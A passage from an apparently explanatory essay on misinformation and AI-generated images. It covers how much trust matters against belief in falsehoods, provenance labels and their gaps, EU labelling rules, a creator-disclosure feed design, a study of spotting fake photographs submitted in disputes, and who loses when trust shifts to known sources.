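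If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points, to 57. Reliable news makes up 95% of items, so people could produce the same gain by accepting 1.5 / 0.95, or about 1.6 percentage points, more of it, which would raise acceptance from 60% to 61.6%. (In Acerbi and colleagues' simulation the figure is about one point, but the exact calculation gives 1.6.) The rise needed depends on how common misinformation is.

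| Share of items that are false | Rise in acceptance of true items that equals cutting belief in false ones from 30% to zero |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 30 points |

If half the items in a feed were false, acceptance of true items would have to rise from 60% to 90%, so fighting falsehoods would be at least as urgent as building trust. But half the items could be AI-made without half being false, because an AI-made picture can illustrate a true story, as the first invented pictures of Maduro's arrest did. If half the pictures were synthetic but only 5% of the claims were false, the required rise in acceptance of true claims would still be 1.6 points. For someone who wants to know what the arrest looked like, however, the relevant figure is the share of invented pictures.

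Oddly, someone who believes everything scores 95 − 5 = 90, far more than the typical participant's 55.5, because the model subtracts as much for accepting a falsehood as it adds for accepting a truth. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that some falsehoods could be much more damaging, but answer that a reliable report could counter each one, so accepting that report would be just as valuable. This works for a false rumour about a vaccine, but not so well for a cloned voice asking for money, since no news report is likely to reach the victim in time.

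The 5% estimate also has limits. Most of the studies behind it rated whole websites as reliable or unreliable and left out personal posts, group chats and memes. They also predate public image generators. Acerbi and colleagues warn that misinformation may be more common in poorer countries. The figure for a teenager's video feed in 2026 could be much higher.

Another version of the model assumes that people who accept misinformation become less likely to believe reliable news. In its most extreme form, the score fell by about 20 points, mainly because people rejected reliable reports. Acerbi and colleagues assumed this effect, and nobody measured it. If something like it exists, blanket distrust would be the most harmful consequence of fakes.

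### Provenance records and labels in 2026

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has written that people are moving from "assuming what we see is real" to "starting with skepticism", according to Briefly's *Is AI slop training us to be better critical thinkers?* In the first section's terms, this means starting with a high c. The result is calibrated skepticism if a known source or an independent report can then lower c, and blanket distrust if nothing can. Much therefore depends on what platforms tell people about where a post came from.

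One technical answer is C2PA, a standard for attaching a digitally signed record to a file. The signature helps software verify the file's origin, but it doesn't show that a caption is true. A screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and altering an image can damage a watermark such as SynthID.

Platforms also use these signals inconsistently. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI-made files carrying standard provenance signals. Only 61% received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the signals after upload. Among deepfakes that experts had identified on the platforms, 33% had a label.

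A missing label is weak evidence that something is real. Suppose 30% of the clips in a feed are AI-made, platforms label a third of those, and they never label a genuine clip by mistake. About 22% of the unlabelled clips are still AI-made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels can also change what people believe about unlabelled posts.

Until most cameras and platforms support records that certify genuine pictures, people who require such a record will reject many genuine pictures. If one genuine photograph in ten carries a record and no fake does, a viewer who trusts only photographs with a record avoids every fake but rejects 90% of genuine ones.

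Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that make or use AI to label content that looks authentic but isn't, as Constantin reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. Systems launched after 2 August had to do this from the start, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. The systems already on the market include most of the chatbots and image generators that people used last summer, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

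The marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, too little time to show results. Ball objects that machines can read the marks but most people can't. Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless the app detects it and displays a label. The duties also fall on companies, and a propagandist who runs a downloaded model at home has an incentive to leave the marks out.

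### Giving creators credit for honesty

Labels that say only "AI" can discourage honest people from using them. LeeYouk interviewed two creators and four social media viewers before designing an alternative. One creator had never disclosed using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator expected viewers to see an AI label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. This fear seems justified, because in 13 experiments that LeeYouk cites, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory.

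These conditions are the reverse of those that keep animal signals honest, since creators lose something by being honest about AI use and often lose nothing by hiding it. LeeYouk designed Unspectacular Feed to make disclosure worthwhile. Creators can state which parts of an image AI changed, how and why, and attach the original picture. The feed shows this information beside the result of an automatic detector and the creator's record of past disclosures. Viewers can also blur the AI-made parts.

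LeeYouk tested it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Fifteen creators each uploaded three posts with AI-made or AI-edited pictures, and 15 viewers each assessed nine posts. The creators said the disclosures helped them explain their choices. The viewers used the disclosures and the creators' records to judge trustworthiness but questioned the detector's reliability.

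Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. That distinction is sensible because an honest account of how someone made a picture doesn't prove that the event happened. But the study had too few participants to show how common the distinction would be, or whether people would open a production record while scrolling.

### Photographs as evidence in court

Courts and complaints departments have to decide whether to accept a doubtful picture. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested whether people could tell real from AI-made photographs of the kind submitted in everyday disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels. The researchers collected 200 real photographs and made 1,200 matching fakes with six image generators. Overall, 136 lay people were right 64.8% of the time. On images from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image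 and Flux-2-Max, they scored 48.5% and 51%, no better than chance.

The researchers gave the same task to four AI models. None of them called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the Gemini images. A verdict of "fake" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence, but a verdict of "real" is almost no evidence. If one in ten submitted photographs came from the Gemini generator, a verdict of "real" would lower the chance that a photograph was fake only from 10% to about 9.5%. The models tested, such as GPT-5.1, are older than those that beat young adults at spotting AI-made portraits, so newer ones may do better.

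The four AI models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model would add little. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models' mistakes. The researchers recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records, and treating every picture as open to challenge.

Courts can also punish people who submit fakes, a power that social media feeds mostly lack. The paper describes a California case in which the court rejected an AI-made video of a supposed witness and imposed a sanction. Such penalties may discourage fakes in major cases, but they are harder to apply to small claims. For example, the paper mentions customers who allegedly got refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and platforms could not identify the pictures as AI-made.

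### Who loses when trust moves to known sources

If people believe a recording because they know its source, strangers are the least likely to be believed. In the worked example, the viewer who trusted only careful accounts rejected 112 real clips from strangers. In real life, some clips like these would be the only footage of an event, filmed by a bystander.

Recordings have helped people whose word others tend to doubt. Rini points out that members of marginalised groups were especially unlikely to be believed in the nineteenth century, when people had to rely on testimony alone. More recently, phone videos of American police brutality against Black people have given victims and witnesses a way to confront a disbelieving public. Officials whom people already tend to believe have less need of video.

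Trust in established institutions has also harmed the same groups. Habgood-Coote argues that the main harms of bad photographic practice have fallen on racialised minorities. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers and printers set up colour film for white skin, so genuine photographs often misled viewers by losing dark-skinned faces in shadow.

Lesser-known news outlets are also at a disadvantage. Acerbi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess, Lerner and colleagues in which people accepted 65% of reliable news from prominent websites, such as *The New York Times*, but 48% from less prominent ones, such as *Politico* and *The Atlantic*. People would probably accept even less from a new local site. In the same research, a digital-literacy lesson made people accept more news from the prominent outlets and less from the others.

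Known sources can vouch for unknown ones, for example when a newspaper traces the person who filmed a clip and confirms when and where it was filmed. In the worked example, independent reports confirmed about 67 of the 112 real clips. The other 45 showed events that nobody else had reported.
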